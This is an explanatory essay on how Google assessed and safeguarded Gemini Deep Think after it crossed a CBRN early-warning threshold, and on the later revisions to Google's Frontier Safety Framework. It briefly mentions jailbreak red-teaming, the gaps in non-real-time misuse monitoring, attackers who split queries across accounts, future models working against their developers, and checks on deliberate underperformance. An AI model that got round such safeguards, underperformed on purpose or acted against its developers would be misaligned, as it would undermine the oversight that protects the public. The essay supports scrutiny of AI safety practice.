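Google blocks such help with what it calls model-level and system-level interventions, which it did not describe individually. In general, model-level means training the model to refuse, and system-level means using separate software to screen prompts and answers. Google said it could update the interventions quickly when it discovered new kinds of misuse. It also said that limiting how many prompts subscribers can send made harmful information harder to extract.

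A second layer works after the model has answered. An automated system flags possible misuse, and human reviewers, including CBRN experts, then read the flagged prompts and responses. Because this monitoring doesn't happen in real time, it can be slower and more powerful than a real-time filter, but it can't stop the user from receiving the answer. If reviewers confirm egregious misuse, Google may disable the account. Google also uses what it learns from the monitoring to improve the real-time safeguards.

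Google argued that building a CBRN weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the safeguards many chances to catch an attempt. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI's research indicated an attacker would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months. This argument is convincing for a novice who needs help at every stage and asks for it from one account. It is less convincing for someone who is stuck on a single bottleneck, or who spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

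Red teams also tried to break the safeguards, including with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's protections. Some jailbreaks were universal, meaning they work for many requests, and others targeted a single request. Google did not say how often either kind succeeded.

Google reported no new security measures for the model's weights, since it already met the level its framework recommended for CBRN Uplift Level 1. That level was SL2, the second of five on a scale from the research organisation RAND. SL2 is meant to stop most opportunistic professional hackers, while SL3 also covers criminal syndicates and insiders.

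Before launch, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case in which Google's staff concluded, from the safeguards and the red-teaming results, that the safeguards addressed the risks they had identified. Google did not publish the safety case, so outsiders can't assess the argument.

### How Google disclosed the warning

Google did not disclose the warning in its launch post. It wrote that it was "taking a deeper look at risks that come with increased complexity" and mentioned "planned mitigations for critical capability levels", but did not name CBRN weapons or say that the model had crossed a threshold. Google did report that the model refused too many harmless requests, and it referred readers to the model card for further safety results.

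The Decoder reported the model card's warning along with the safeguards, which it said included filtering dangerous outputs. Google was vaguer in the CBRN section of the card, where it mentioned only "interventions that prevent the model from providing dangerous responses".

Even so, Google disclosed more, and sooner, than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published Deep Think's 20-page card on the day of release. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any such suggestion was "inaccurate". When the 2.5 Pro card appeared, it was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its safety information "meager".

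### Google beside the other companies

Google was the third of four companies to issue such a warning within about three months. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections as a precaution for nearly the same reason. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) compared the four companies in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards prevent those abilities from causing harm. Stein-Perlman noted that AI companies had relied on the first argument until May 2025, and that all four now relied on the second for biological weapons. The table gives Stein-Perlman's assessment of how well each company supported the second argument.

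| Company and model | Safeguards against misuse | Security against theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May) | Reasonable outline and decent evidence of robustness | Adequate if the company's claims are true, but with a dubious exception for many insiders |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent (July) | Reasonable outline and decent evidence, though less than Anthropic | No substantial information; probably slightly above SL2 |
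| Google, Deep Think (August) | Almost no information | SL2, a credible claim but too weak |
| xAI, Grok 4 (warning in August) | Filters of unstated design; other claims dubious | Claim of protection against non-state thieves "very implausible" |

Stein-Perlman complained that Google had not said that it used classifiers to block dangerous outputs, let alone how robust they were. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not published full and valid safety cases either, but both had given outsiders something to examine.

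Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had not shown that their previous models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked dangerous abilities. This objection has some force because 2.5 Pro had matched or beaten human experts on the published biology and chemistry tests. If 2.5 Pro was already at the critical level, Google added its extra safeguards months too late.

### Should Google have published more?

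Google said it withheld its threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to keep those details secret, because a list of the scenarios and stages where the model helps most would tell an attacker what to ask it and could draw the attention of people who had not thought of trying.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason for withholding all evidence about the safeguards. An attacker would learn little about how to build a weapon from knowing how many dangerous requests the safeguards block, or how long skilled testers needed to find a jailbreak. Google has since published this kind of evidence in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has eight pages on misuse safeguards, including tests of how well they cover CBRN requests and resist jailbreaks. For the most sensitive material, Google could have let an independent auditor read the safety case in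 confidence and publish a verdict.

The dispute over security is about who might steal the model. In version 3 of its framework, Google defended SL2 by arguing that the attackers who would gain most from CBRN uplift have limited resources and, unlike a criminal syndicate, probably could not steal the weights. Stein-Perlman thought SL3 was appropriate because a more capable group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them, so that an extremist would need no hacking skills to get them. Google did not address this possibility in its argument, although it acknowledged in the same passage that a leak could be highly damaging.

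Google later moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, it raised its recommendation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

Stein-Perlman considered misuse through a company's own service a fairly small problem compared with stolen weights and future models that work against their developers. On this view, Deep Think mattered mostly as a test of whether companies make honest, checkable safety claims before the risks grow.

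### A new definition of the critical level

On 22 September 2025, less than eight weeks after the warning, Google published version 3 of the framework, which redefined CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reached the level under version 2 if it made an attacker with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Under version 3, it reaches the level if its help to attackers with low to medium resources, in a set of reference scenarios, results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

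Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises one attacker's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million. That tripling might count as a substantial increase in ability under version 2, but it adds only 0.02 expected deaths per attempt. Reaching a severe scale would take very many attempts or a much deadlier weapon.

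In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance and safeguards. Google DeepMind later said its new method assesses real-world harm more directly, whereas the old one looked mainly at a model's abilities in isolation.

This is a sensible aim, because a model that helps with one stage of an attack may add no real danger if every attacker fails at the next stage. But the new definition depends heavily on how many people will try and how often they would succeed, the numbers Google knows least about. Its own red-teamers had disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI. Google DeepMind conceded that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and said it uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios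 matter most.

The text alone doesn't make clear whether the new level is harder to reach. Adding attackers with medium resources makes it easier because more people count, but requiring severe expected harm makes it harder.

Under version 3, Google still measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it can consider what rival models offer when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

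### The November verdict

Google DeepMind settled the question about Deep Think in November 2025, when it wrote in its safety report on a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

Google DeepMind gave no details of this analysis, such as what new tests it ran or what the outside testers finally found. It also didn't say whether it had judged the model by the version 2 definition or the new one. The order of the passage suggests the old one, since the "updated" framework is mentioned only in the next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro. If so, the finding answers the question that the August card left open. If Google used the new definition, it might have judged Deep Think against a different threshold from the one that prompted the safeguards.

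The same report put Gemini 3 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, although Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the published biology benchmarks. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain on the cloning questions over Deep Think, the previous best model. Google DeepMind found no significant change on SecureBio's virology test.

Expert red-teaming produced very different results. The experts had credited Deep Think with "substantial uplift" over web searches in some parts of an attack, but found that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal uplift in all four CBRN domains. Its main benefit was saving time by summarising public information. Its answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already online.

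A change of method may explain part of this. For Gemini 3 Pro, each stage of the scenarios came with a short summary of what a person could find on the internet alone. Google described no such summaries for Deep Think, whose red-teamers estimated in a survey how much it would help. A written baseline makes it harder to credit a model with information that anyone can look up. Deep Think's longer thinking may also have given it a real advantage in planning that multiple-choice tests don't measure. Google DeepMind published too little to separate these explanations from the effect of the new definition.

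Outside testers broadly agreed with Google about Gemini 3 Pro. In chemistry and biology, they found it might save time for people with technical training but was of minimal use to others, and sometimes made them do worse. In the radiological and nuclear domains, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift.

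Google DeepMind kept CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It also clarified that they should block answers that give concrete help with an attack, but not answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook.

### The laboratory trial

Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded it. Google DeepMind cited the trial because written tests are poor evidence about tasks that depend on hands-on skill, but it did not report the numbers.

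The description very probably refers to the trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, which it closely matches. That trial found no significant benefit from AI. This is the best public evidence for Google's verdict, because it suggests that models of Deep Think's generation gave little practical help to beginners in a laboratory.

The trial doesn't settle the matter, because few participants finished and Deep Think was not among the listed models. Google DeepMind cited the trial in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro but did not say whether it informed the analysis of Deep Think. The verdict on Deep Think is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on Google's account.

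### Tracked levels and later Gemini models

After version 3, the critical level covered only severe harm, so a model could make smaller attacks more likely without reaching it. In version 3.1, Google introduced tracked capability levels to cover these smaller attacks. A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if its help to attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and a governance body must accept that risk before general release. Only the critical level also requires a safety case.

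In a post, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new levels in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), but pointed out that Google had not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The two CBRN definitions differ in little else, so that line largely determines which level applies. The GovAI member also criticised Google for relying on internal judgement and for not saying when outside experts would take part or who inside the company can block a release.

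Google applied both levels to Gemini 4 Argon, a far more capable model. On 30 September 2026 it announced it would withhold Argon from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's October report on the model devotes 12 pages to CBRN risk, with separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels. It also covers outside testing and whether the model might have deliberately underperformed.

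Version 3.1 also allows Google to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the remaining risk. This exception seems to fit cases like the gold version of Deep Think.

Google may now also respond to an alert by updating the threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. In 2025 it had described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, whereas the version 3.1 glossary places them "marginally earlier". Raising a threshold that triggers alerts too early is reasonable, since staff may stop taking frequent false alarms seriously. But without a published CBRN threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects an error or lowers the standard.
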